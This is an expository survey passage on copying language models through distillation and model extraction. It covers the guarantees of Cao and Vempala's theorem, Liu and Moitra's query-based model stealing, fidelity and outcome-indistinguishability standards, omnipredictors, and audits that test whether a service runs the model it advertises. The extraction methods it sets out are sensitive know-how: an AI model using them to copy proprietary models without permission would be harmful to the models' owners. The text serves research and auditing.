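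| Window k | Error ε | Stopping threshold per token | Most steps with a larger drop | Smallest network, in nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 4,328 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 6,925 | 8.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 43,279 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.000025 | 432,791 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |

In general, for a vocabulary of fixed size and distinguishers with at most ℓ nodes and running time τ, the copy has

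$$O\Big(\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4}\Big)\ \text{nodes and running time}\ \ \tau\cdot(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$$

The length of the text does not appear in either bound. A second version of the theorem also limits the number of bits that each node stores, so the network cannot perform a huge computation by using very long numbers.

The size bound is polynomial, but the time bound is exponential in k. Even for binary text, with k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the procedure must allow networks that take more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ steps per token. The best network may need far less time, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

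### Text that is easy to write and hard to complete

Some of this running time seems unavoidable. Cao and Vempala consider texts such as "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97", but with much larger numbers. A program can write such texts quickly by choosing two random primes, multiplying them and printing the sentence. A next-token predictor has to print the product before the factors, so it must factor the product to complete the sentence.

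If factoring is hard, no efficient next-token predictor can do this when the numbers are long enough. Cao and Vempala prove that the total variation distance between its output and the true texts is then at least 0.99. A small distinguisher can detect the failure by multiplying the proposed factors. The theorem still applies to this target because a network with few nodes but exponential time can try all possible factors.

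Whether an efficient copy exists therefore depends on who writes the beginning of the text. If the copy produces whole texts, it can choose the primes first and match the target exactly. Xiao's copier did the same thing when it chose a label before finding a number to fit it. The copy can't choose the primes first if a user supplies the product.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers. The general argument applies to any family of models in which adding a distinguisher to a member produces a slightly larger member. But Cao and Vempala worked out the construction and the resulting bounds only for recurrent networks whose nodes can also multiply and divide.

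A more serious assumption is that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size. Gradient descent, the usual training method, comes with no such guarantee, and a loss that has stopped falling may only mean that the optimizer is stuck. Błasiok and colleagues allow for some error of this kind in their version. The same step works here. At a size where the lowest loss has stalled, a network whose loss is η above the minimum limits distinguishers to an advantage of

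$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4k\eta}$$

With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.22 for η = 0.001 and 0.64 for η = 0.01, so a training error of 0.01 per token makes the guarantee almost useless.

The theorem avoids the earlier hardness results for efficient copiers because this assumption leaves the difficulty of finding a good copy to the optimizer. The theorem does not establish how much text is needed, since it uses the expected loss over the target's whole distribution. Cao and Vempala list the number of samples as an open question.

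Cao and Vempala present the theorem as an answer to the worry that a model's small errors accumulate as it writes. The theorem covers errors that accumulate within a window of k tokens when the text before the window comes from the training distribution. It therefore does not cover a copy that has been continuing its own output for a thousand tokens.

The advantage is also an average over positions. Suppose the texts are 1,000-token solutions to maths problems, with the answer in the last ten tokens. Only 19 of the 1,000 ten-token windows touch the answer, so a distinguisher that checks only answers has an advantage of at most 0.019. A copy could get every answer wrong and still pass at ε = 0.1. Cao and Vempala suggest that if a small network can check mathematical derivations, minimizing the loss yields a model that writes correct ones. That holds only if mistakes would appear in a large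 enough share of the windows, or if ε is very small.

### Training a copy on a target's outputs

What follows is an inference from Cao and Vempala's theorem, because they do not discuss copying another model. Suppose the training texts are conversations in which prompts come from a fixed source and the target writes the responses. A copier that trains on them is doing next-token prediction with the target as p. *Distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs, often works this way. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains that many commercial models do not reveal their logits, the scores from which they compute token probabilities. The copier then has only sampled responses, and standard fine-tuning minimizes their negative log-probability. This loss usually counts only the response tokens, but the block argument appears to carry over because it treats the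 continuation at each position separately.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the copier would get a model whose next k tokens pass every small test, on average over conversations like those it trained on. The tests could cover format, tone, grammar or short calculations. The copier would not need to know which tests people will run or how the target works. The factoring problem would not arise in its original form, because a target that is an efficient next-token predictor cannot complete those sentences.

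The bound does not depend on the target's size, so in principle the copy could be much smaller than the target. At realistic settings, though, the bound is too large to show this. If the target's own network fits within the 3.2 × 10¹³ nodes in the table, we already know that a good copy of that size exists, because the target is a perfect copy of itself. The theorem would still show that minimizing the loss finds a good copy.

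The theorem guarantees little about responses to unusual prompts. If one prompt in a thousand asks about tax law, a copy can get every such response wrong and add at most 0.001 to a distinguisher's advantage. If no training prompt mentions tax law, the theorem does not limit how the copy responds to questions about it. A user who chooses odd prompts is a stronger tester than any distinguisher the theorem covers.

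A copy can also pass the test and still fail at reasoning that runs longer than the window. Suppose the copy makes a visible mistake in 1% of ten-token windows and the target makes none. The best distinguisher that looks for these mistakes has advantage 0.01, so the copy easily passes at ε = 0.1. But 2,000 tokens of reasoning contain 200 such windows, and if the mistakes are independent, the copy avoids them in all 200 only 13% of the time. Raising the window length k to 2,000 would cover the whole argument, but the stopping threshold would fall to 0.00000125 per token and the time bound would grow enormously.

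A copier with more access to the target can address part of this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes one method in which the copy writes the text and the target supplies its next-token probabilities at each point, so the copy gets feedback on its own mistakes. The theorem does not cover this method because it assumes a fixed distribution of earlier texts, which here changes as the copy learns. Farina and Perdomo's Defensive Generation needs no fixed distribution, but it covers only single tokens after real text.

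### Getting close in total variation distance by asking questions

With enough access and a simple enough target, a copier can meet the stricter standard. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, let the copier make *conditional queries*, in which it supplies any opening and receives a random continuation from the target. They assume that the target has low *rank*, which is defined using a table for each length t. The table has a row for every opening of t tokens and a column for every possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation given that opening. The target has rank S if, at every t, all the rows are weighted sums of at most S of them. S numbers then capture everything about an opening that affects what comes next. A hidden Markov model, which generates text while moving at random between S hidden states, has rank at most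 S.

For any such target, their algorithm produces a copy within total variation distance η with probability at least 1 − η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1/η. This guarantee covers the whole text, with no limit on the window.

Queries matter because low-rank targets can be hard to copy from samples alone. Suppose a target prints 1,000 random bits followed by a label, which is the parity of a hidden set of those bits, flipped 10% of the time. Its rank is 2, because an opening of a given length affects what follows only through the parity of the hidden-set bits it contains. Finding the hidden set from random samples is the hard noisy parity problem from earlier sections, but it is easy with queries. The copier supplies 1,000 bits, asks for the label 25 times and takes the majority, then flips one bit and repeats. If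 the majority changes, that bit belongs to the hidden set. About 25,000 queries are enough to test every bit.

For general low-rank targets, the algorithm stores a small set of openings of each length whose continuations can represent all the others. As the copy generates text, it tracks the weights that express the current text in terms of the stored openings. Each new token requires converting the weights to the next set, and small errors in these conversions could compound until they ruin the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimization problem after each token, which moves the current estimate to the nearest suitable distribution in KL divergence. This adds computation during generation, but the copy needs no further queries to the target.

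In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out that hidden Markov models are too simple to write meaningful language. They replace the probabilities in the table with logits, defined here as the log-probability of each next token minus its average over the vocabulary. Real language models come much closer to having low rank with logits than with probabilities. If the low-rank approximation is good enough, an algorithm that can query the logits after any opening produces a copy close in total variation distance in polynomial time. Samples alone are still not enough, because a target with logit rank 2 can also encode noisy parities. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a small model of children's stories, produced a copy that writes mostly readable text, with lapses such as "One day was a little girl".

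The theorem needs a much better approximation than the one measured in OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. It requires the error to fall like a large power of the rank, but the measured error fell only like the rank to the power −0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 therefore cut the error by about 37%, and halving the error would require multiplying the rank by about 1,000.

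## What makes a copy good enough for use

Someone who cannot copy a target model exactly has to decide which differences matter. A copy can do well by one standard and badly by another. The standards include total variation distance, outcome indistinguishability (OI), and others used in research on *model extraction*, which is copying a model by querying it.

### Five standards for a copy

| Standard | What it requires | What a copy may still get wrong |
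|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The same output as the target on every input | Nothing that users can observe |
| Fidelity | The same output as the target on most inputs from a chosen distribution | Rare inputs |
| Task accuracy | The correct answer on most inputs | Which mistakes the target makes |
| Total variation distance | Nearly the same probability as the target for every set of outputs | Rare inputs |
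| OI | No noticeable advantage for any distinguisher in a chosen class | Rare inputs, and anything the class cannot check |

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) defined the first three in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They also considered copying a network's exact weights, which is impossible from outputs alone because different weights can compute the same function. In many networks, for example, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's outputs.

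Even functional equivalence can be infeasible to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues describe two-layer networks that output 0 except on a tiny part of the input space, which a copier has to find by trial and error. With 8-bit pixels as inputs and a layer of just 30 neurons, this can take about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries. Checking the result can also be infeasible, since deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights.

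Fidelity and accuracy are easier to measure. Given N test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, a target f and a copy $\hat f$,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. Suppose a target answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a copy answers 95% correctly. If the copy's mistakes are all ones that the target also makes, its fidelity is 95%. If they have no mistakes in common, its fidelity is only 85%. Someone who wants good answers would be equally happy with either copy, but someone who wants to study the target's faults needs the first.

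Training a copy on a target's outputs passes on some of the target's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared small classifiers of particle-collision data trained with and without a larger model as teacher. In all 30 pairs, the copy repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that no metric appeared in all of them. They recommend reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's accuracy. A third metric, *transferability*, is the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the target. Results for it are hard to compare because the largest change researchers allowed to an input ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12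 papers that reported it.

For a deterministic target and copy, total variation distance equals 1 minus fidelity when both are measured on the same distribution of inputs. This no longer holds when the target's answers are random, as a language model's usually are. Suppose a target chooses action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time. Two independent answers from this target agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A copy that always chooses A agrees with the target 70% of the time, more often than the target agrees with itself, even though the copy's total variation distance from the target is 0.3.

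*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) partly addresses this problem by dividing the copy's agreement score by the score that a fresh answer from the target would get. This keeps the target's randomness from counting against the copy. But in the example above, a copy that never chooses B would score 0.70/0.58, or about 1.2, on the same kind of ratio without the paper's weighting of the two actions. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a copy has the right distribution.

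### A copy that fails on 1% of prompts

Suppose a copy behaves exactly like its target on 99% of prompts and prints nonsense on the other 1%, which are all about tax law. Its total variation distance from the target is at most 0.01, so no distinguisher that sees one ordinary prompt and its response can have an advantage above 0.01, however much computing power it has. Fidelity is 99%, and task accuracy is at most one percentage point below the target's. The copy is useless to a tax lawyer even though it is excellent by all of these standards.

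The standards are averages over test prompts, and the lawyer's prompts have a different distribution. If no prompt is more than r times as common among a user's prompts as among the test prompts, the copy's distance from the target for that user is at most r times its distance in testing. For the lawyer, r is 100, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. For an accountant who asks about tax law 10% of the time, r is 10 and the copy fails on one prompt in ten. If the test prompts include none of the prompts a user cares about, no finite r exists.

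The argument about small groups of patients also applies to efficient distinguishers. On ordinary prompts, a test for tax lawyers has only a hundredth of the advantage it has on tax questions. To keep its advantage on tax questions below 0.05, the copier needs ε = 0.0005 on ordinary prompts, provided the class of distinguishers contains such tests. In the correction loop for yes-or-no outcomes, that raises the limit on the number of corrections from 100 to a million. If the copier knows in advance that tax law matters, collecting extra tax questions and testing the copy on them separately takes much less work.

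### One copy for many decisions

Total variation distance has the same weakness, so the example gives no reason to choose one standard over the other. The main argument for judging a copy's fitness for use by outcome indistinguishability is that the uses can serve as distinguishers.

Suppose a company uses a language model to turn customers' emails into database records, and a short program checks whether each record is valid. Together, the company's software and the checking program form a distinguisher. If 97% of the target's records pass and the copy satisfies OI with ε = 0.01 for a class that includes this distinguisher, at least 96% of the copy's records pass. The guarantee holds only if the emails come from the tested distribution and success is defined in a way the checking program can compute.

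Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed this idea for predictions that people use to make decisions. Let ℓ(y, t) be the cost of taking action t when the outcome is y, and let $k_\ell(p)$ be the action with the lowest expected cost when the outcome is 1 with probability p. Someone who trusts a copy's prediction $\tilde p(x)$ will take the action $k_\ell(\tilde p(x))$. To test whether this works at least as well as some simple rule c, which picks an action c(x) directly from the input, take the distinguisher

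$$u(x,y)=\ell\big(y,c(x)\big)-\ell\big(y,k_\ell(\tilde p(x))\big)$$

The distinguisher u returns the rule's loss minus the loss from following the copy, and rescaling turns this number into a probability of answering 1. When the copy generates the outcomes, its predictions are the true probabilities, so following them is the best possible policy and the average of u cannot be negative. If the copy satisfies OI with error ε for this distinguisher, the average of u on real outcomes is at least −ε. The average loss from following the copy is therefore at most ε higher than the average loss from following the rule.

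An *omnipredictor* is a predictor that has this property for every loss function in some family and every rule in some class. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the concept. The copier trains the predictor once, without knowing which loss functions its users will have. Reingold (2024) called this approach "Learn Now, Optimize Later" in *Algorithmic Fairness, Loss Minimization and Outcome Indistinguishability*.

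The earlier example shows both what this guarantees and what it requires. Suppose its four types of input are types of patient. Types 1 and 3 have a disease with probability 0.8, and types 2 and 4 with probability 0.4. Treating any patient incurs a loss of 1, and leaving a sick patient untreated incurs a loss of 2, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/2. The available rules can only distinguish patients in {1, 2} from those in {3, 4}.

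| Basis for decisions | Who gets treated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target's true probabilities | Types 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| Best rule based on the two groups | Everyone | 1.00 |
| Copy that predicts 0.6 for everyone | Everyone | 1.00 |
| Copy that predicts 0.4 for types 1 and 3, and 0.8 for types 2 and 4 | Types 2 and 4 | 1.30 |

The copy that predicts 0.6 does as well as the best rule. It also works for a second hospital, where leaving a sick patient untreated has a loss of only 1.5 and treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 2/3. Doctors who use the copy there treat nobody, and their average loss is 0.90, which is again the best that any rule based on the groups can do. Using the true probabilities would reduce the average loss to 0.80. An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best rule in the class, so it can be much less useful than the target if the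 target uses information that those rules cannot express.

The last copy in the table is multiaccurate, but it is not calibrated, because only 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a prediction of 0.8 are sick. A doctor who trusts it expects an average cost of 0.90 but ends up with 1.30, more than the cost of treating everyone.

Gopalan and colleagues show that calibration and a form of multiaccuracy together are enough. Calibration ensures that acting on the predictions costs what the copy implies it will. Multiaccuracy ensures that the copy also gives the right cost for each rule c. The difference between a rule's real and predicted cost is

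$$\mathbb E_x\big[(p^*(x)-\tilde p(x))\,\partial\ell(c(x))\big],\qquad \partial\ell(t)=\ell(1,t)-\ell(0,t)$$

so the copy must be accurate on average when each input has weight ∂ℓ(c(x)). In the first hospital, the weight is 2 for patients whom the rule leaves untreated and 0 for the rest. The copy's average prediction therefore has to be right for the untreated patients under each rule.

These weighted functions can be much harder to learn than the original rules, and the copier needs a weak agnostic learner for them. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, ∂ℓ(t) is simply −t, so multiaccuracy for the original class is enough. In this case, their algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating. It calls the learner on the order of 1/σ² times, where σ is the learner's guaranteed advantage. The best full multicalibration method they compare it with needs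 on the order of 1/(α²σ⁴) calls, where α is the allowed error. If α = σ = 0.1 and the hidden constants are 1, their algorithm needs 100 calls and the multicalibration method needs a million.

*Omnipredictors* had shown that multicalibration is enough for every convex cost function whose value does not change too steeply with the action. The approach of Gopalan and colleagues also covers non-convex costs when it uses a richer class of weighted functions. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends this approach beyond yes-or-no outcomes by having the copy predict a list of statistics from which users can approximate their expected costs. For squared error, the averages of y and y² are enough, so a copy that predicts hospital bills would need to give such users only two numbers per patient rather than a whole distribution.

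The corresponding theory for text is less developed. Farina and Perdomo hope their method will lead to faster algorithms for omniprediction in richer settings.

### Uses that the distinguishers leave out

Efficient distinguishers cannot check some properties that depend on all of a target's outputs, such as how many times it answers 1, which matters for some uses. Suppose exactly 1,000 of a million lottery tickets win a prize, and no efficient test can predict which. A copy that lets each ticket win independently with probability 0.001 passes every efficient test of a single ticket, but nearly half the time it produces more winners than there are prizes.

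Hu and colleagues call the requirement that a copy always have such a global property *truthfulness*, a term from earlier work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim. A distinguisher could count all the winners among a million tickets, but with 128-bit ticket numbers it would have to read 2¹²⁸ answers. The copier can guarantee the property by building it into the copy, as Hu and colleagues do in their copy with exactly k ones, but only if the copier knows the property and the value of k.

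A cipher must turn different messages into different ciphertexts, or the recipient could not decrypt them. A pseudorandom function doesn't guarantee this. Efficient distinguishers still cannot tell it from a random cipher, because with 128-bit ciphertexts they would need around 2⁶⁴ queries to find two messages with the same ciphertext. The function is therefore good enough for producing realistic ciphertexts, but not for encrypting messages that someone has to decrypt.

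A class of distinguishers should include tests on as many outputs as the user will eventually combine. For example, a lottery organiser who pays out every prize is affected by all the outputs together, so testing single tickets is not enough for him. If the user's system will combine too many outputs for anyone to test in advance, testing cannot replace a proof about how the copy works.

Users may also need the target's actual answers, which the random-bits copy of a pseudorandom function almost never gives. This matters more when users can check answers later by other means. Suppose a target can tell from a scan which patients have a disease, and no efficient method available to the copier can predict its answers. A copy that says "sick" at random half the time might pass every test before a hospital adopts it. Over the next year, patients' symptoms would reveal the correct answers, which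 the original distinguishers lacked, and show that the copy was guessing.

### Human raters and targeted benchmarks

A test of a real language model covers only some of the distinguishers that a theorem would consider, but it shows which of those can tell the copy from the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the copies and ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

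Benchmarks gave a different result. Natural Questions asks for facts that appear in Wikipedia, and the copies did worse on it than the models they started from:

| Training on ChatGPT's outputs | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 questions similar to the benchmark's | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the answer is correct has an advantage of 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16 against the larger model trained on conversations. Before that training, the advantage was 0.11. Training on similar questions reduces it to 0.04. The copies learned mainly what their training data covered.

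The copies did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, the copy trained on the most data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83% of the time. The correlation between the length of the model's answer and the length of ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 for the original model to 0.62 for this copy, compared with 0.67 between two answers from ChatGPT. A distinguisher that looks only at lists and length would have little chance of telling this copy from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the copy's confident, well-organised answers misled raters who did not check the facts. When GPT-4 was the judge, its ratings showed the same trends.

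The raters judged quality, which is different from identifying the target. A copy could lose every comparison with a worse model and still be easy to recognise. The experiment also excluded coding questions and prompts in other languages, because crowd workers could not reliably judge them. The models are now very old, so their benchmark scores are weak evidence of what copying can achieve today. The problem with the raters will probably last longer, because better models make errors that are harder for non-experts to notice.

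### Testing whether a service runs the model it advertises

Companies that sell access to an open model sometimes run an altered version, for instance one with less precise weights to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that a customer can run with nothing but samples. The customer collects responses to the same prompts from the service and from the original model. For each prompt, the test compares responses position by position and counts how many tokens match. It then computes

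$$\text{(similarity within the original)}+\text{(similarity within the service)}-2\times\text{(similarity between them)}$$

where each term is an average over pairs of responses. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance and the result is near 0. A larger result suggests that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, all of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its advantage, the difference between those rates, was about 0.72. The test also usually detected a model that had been briefly fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much less likely to detect a model whose weights had half the usual precision.

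Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

A detectable difference does not necessarily make a model less useful. The measured distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a coding benchmark. For example, one version wrote incorrect code and another printed strings of exclamation marks. The distance between them was large, but both failed nearly every problem.

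Passing the test does not prove that two models are the same. The position-by-position comparison can miss some differences completely. The test also examines only the chosen prompts, which is why *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful. The paper applied the test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, and found that one service's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions.

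### Classifiers that recognise a model by its text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to name the model that wrote a single response. With 10,000 training responses from each of five chat models, it was right 97.1% of the time on new responses, where guessing would give 20%. For a choice between two models, an accuracy of a corresponds to an advantage of 2a − 1:

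| Models to tell apart | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters | 83.4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| One Llama model with two ways of choosing tokens | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Llama and Gemma, both fine-tuned on ChatGPT's dialogues | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on Llama's responses and on Gemma's | 98.9% | 0.98 |

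The classifier relies heavily on word choice. When the words of each response were shuffled, it identified the right one of the five chat models 88.9% of the time. Formatting alone gave 73.1% accuracy. After another model paraphrased the responses, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was right 91.4% of the time, so the models differ in more than their favourite phrases. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when the responses were summarised.

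The last two rows of the table concern copies. Training Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them much more alike. The classifier could tell them apart with 96.5% accuracy before the training, and its advantage afterwards was 0.20. That advantage is at most the sum of its advantages between each copy and ChatGPT, so at least one copy was still distinguishable from ChatGPT with an advantage of 0.10 or more. In the last row, two copies that started from the same model became almost perfectly distinguishable because they learned from different targets.

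A copy that uses the word "certainly" more often than its target fails OI against all efficient distinguishers. That difference would not matter to a user who needs correct code, but it might matter a great deal to a ghostwriter. Choosing a narrower class of distinguishers therefore means deciding which differences users can tolerate. Gudibande's copies matched the target's style but lacked its knowledge, so they would have passed a test of style alone, even for uses that depend on facts.

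### How closely distilled models match their teachers in 2026

More recent work on distillation measures in several ways how close a copy is to its teacher, and the results vary widely with the test. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a copy with under a billion parameters to extract structured information from articles. The copy reliably produced the required format, but so did an untrained model when the software allowed only valid output. On coverage of an article's topics, the untrained model scored 78.5%, the copy 82.8% and the teacher 96.8%, so training closed less than a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher.

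In that paper, when judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of an article, the copy appeared to invent facts much more often than it did, because its claims came from later in the text. Most of the apparent problem disappeared when the judges saw the whole article. A distinguisher can therefore reject a good copy if it has too little information to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

*ResOPD* (2026) tracked the average negative log-probability per token that the teacher assigns to the student's text during training on mathematics. It fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 with a new training method, and to about 0.385 with an existing one. Lower values mean that the teacher assigns the text a higher probability, but they don't always mean that the distributions are closer. For the earlier target that chooses A 70% of the time, a perfect copy averages 0.61, while a copy that always chooses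 A scores 0.36 and so looks better.

Some evidence suggests that real copies become less varied than their targets. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on records of Claude fixing software. The smaller model used every kind of action that Claude did, but its choices were more predictable, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that imitating Claude's procedure could help the smaller model succeed, but a difference of 1.1 percentage points is weak support for this.

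Standard benchmarks can miss other changes. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can generalise well while its predictions still differ substantially from the teacher's, and that distillation can alter social bias in ways ordinary performance scores don't reflect. A company that replaces a model with a distilled copy would have to test for such biases directly, even if the copy matches the original on all the company's usual benchmarks.
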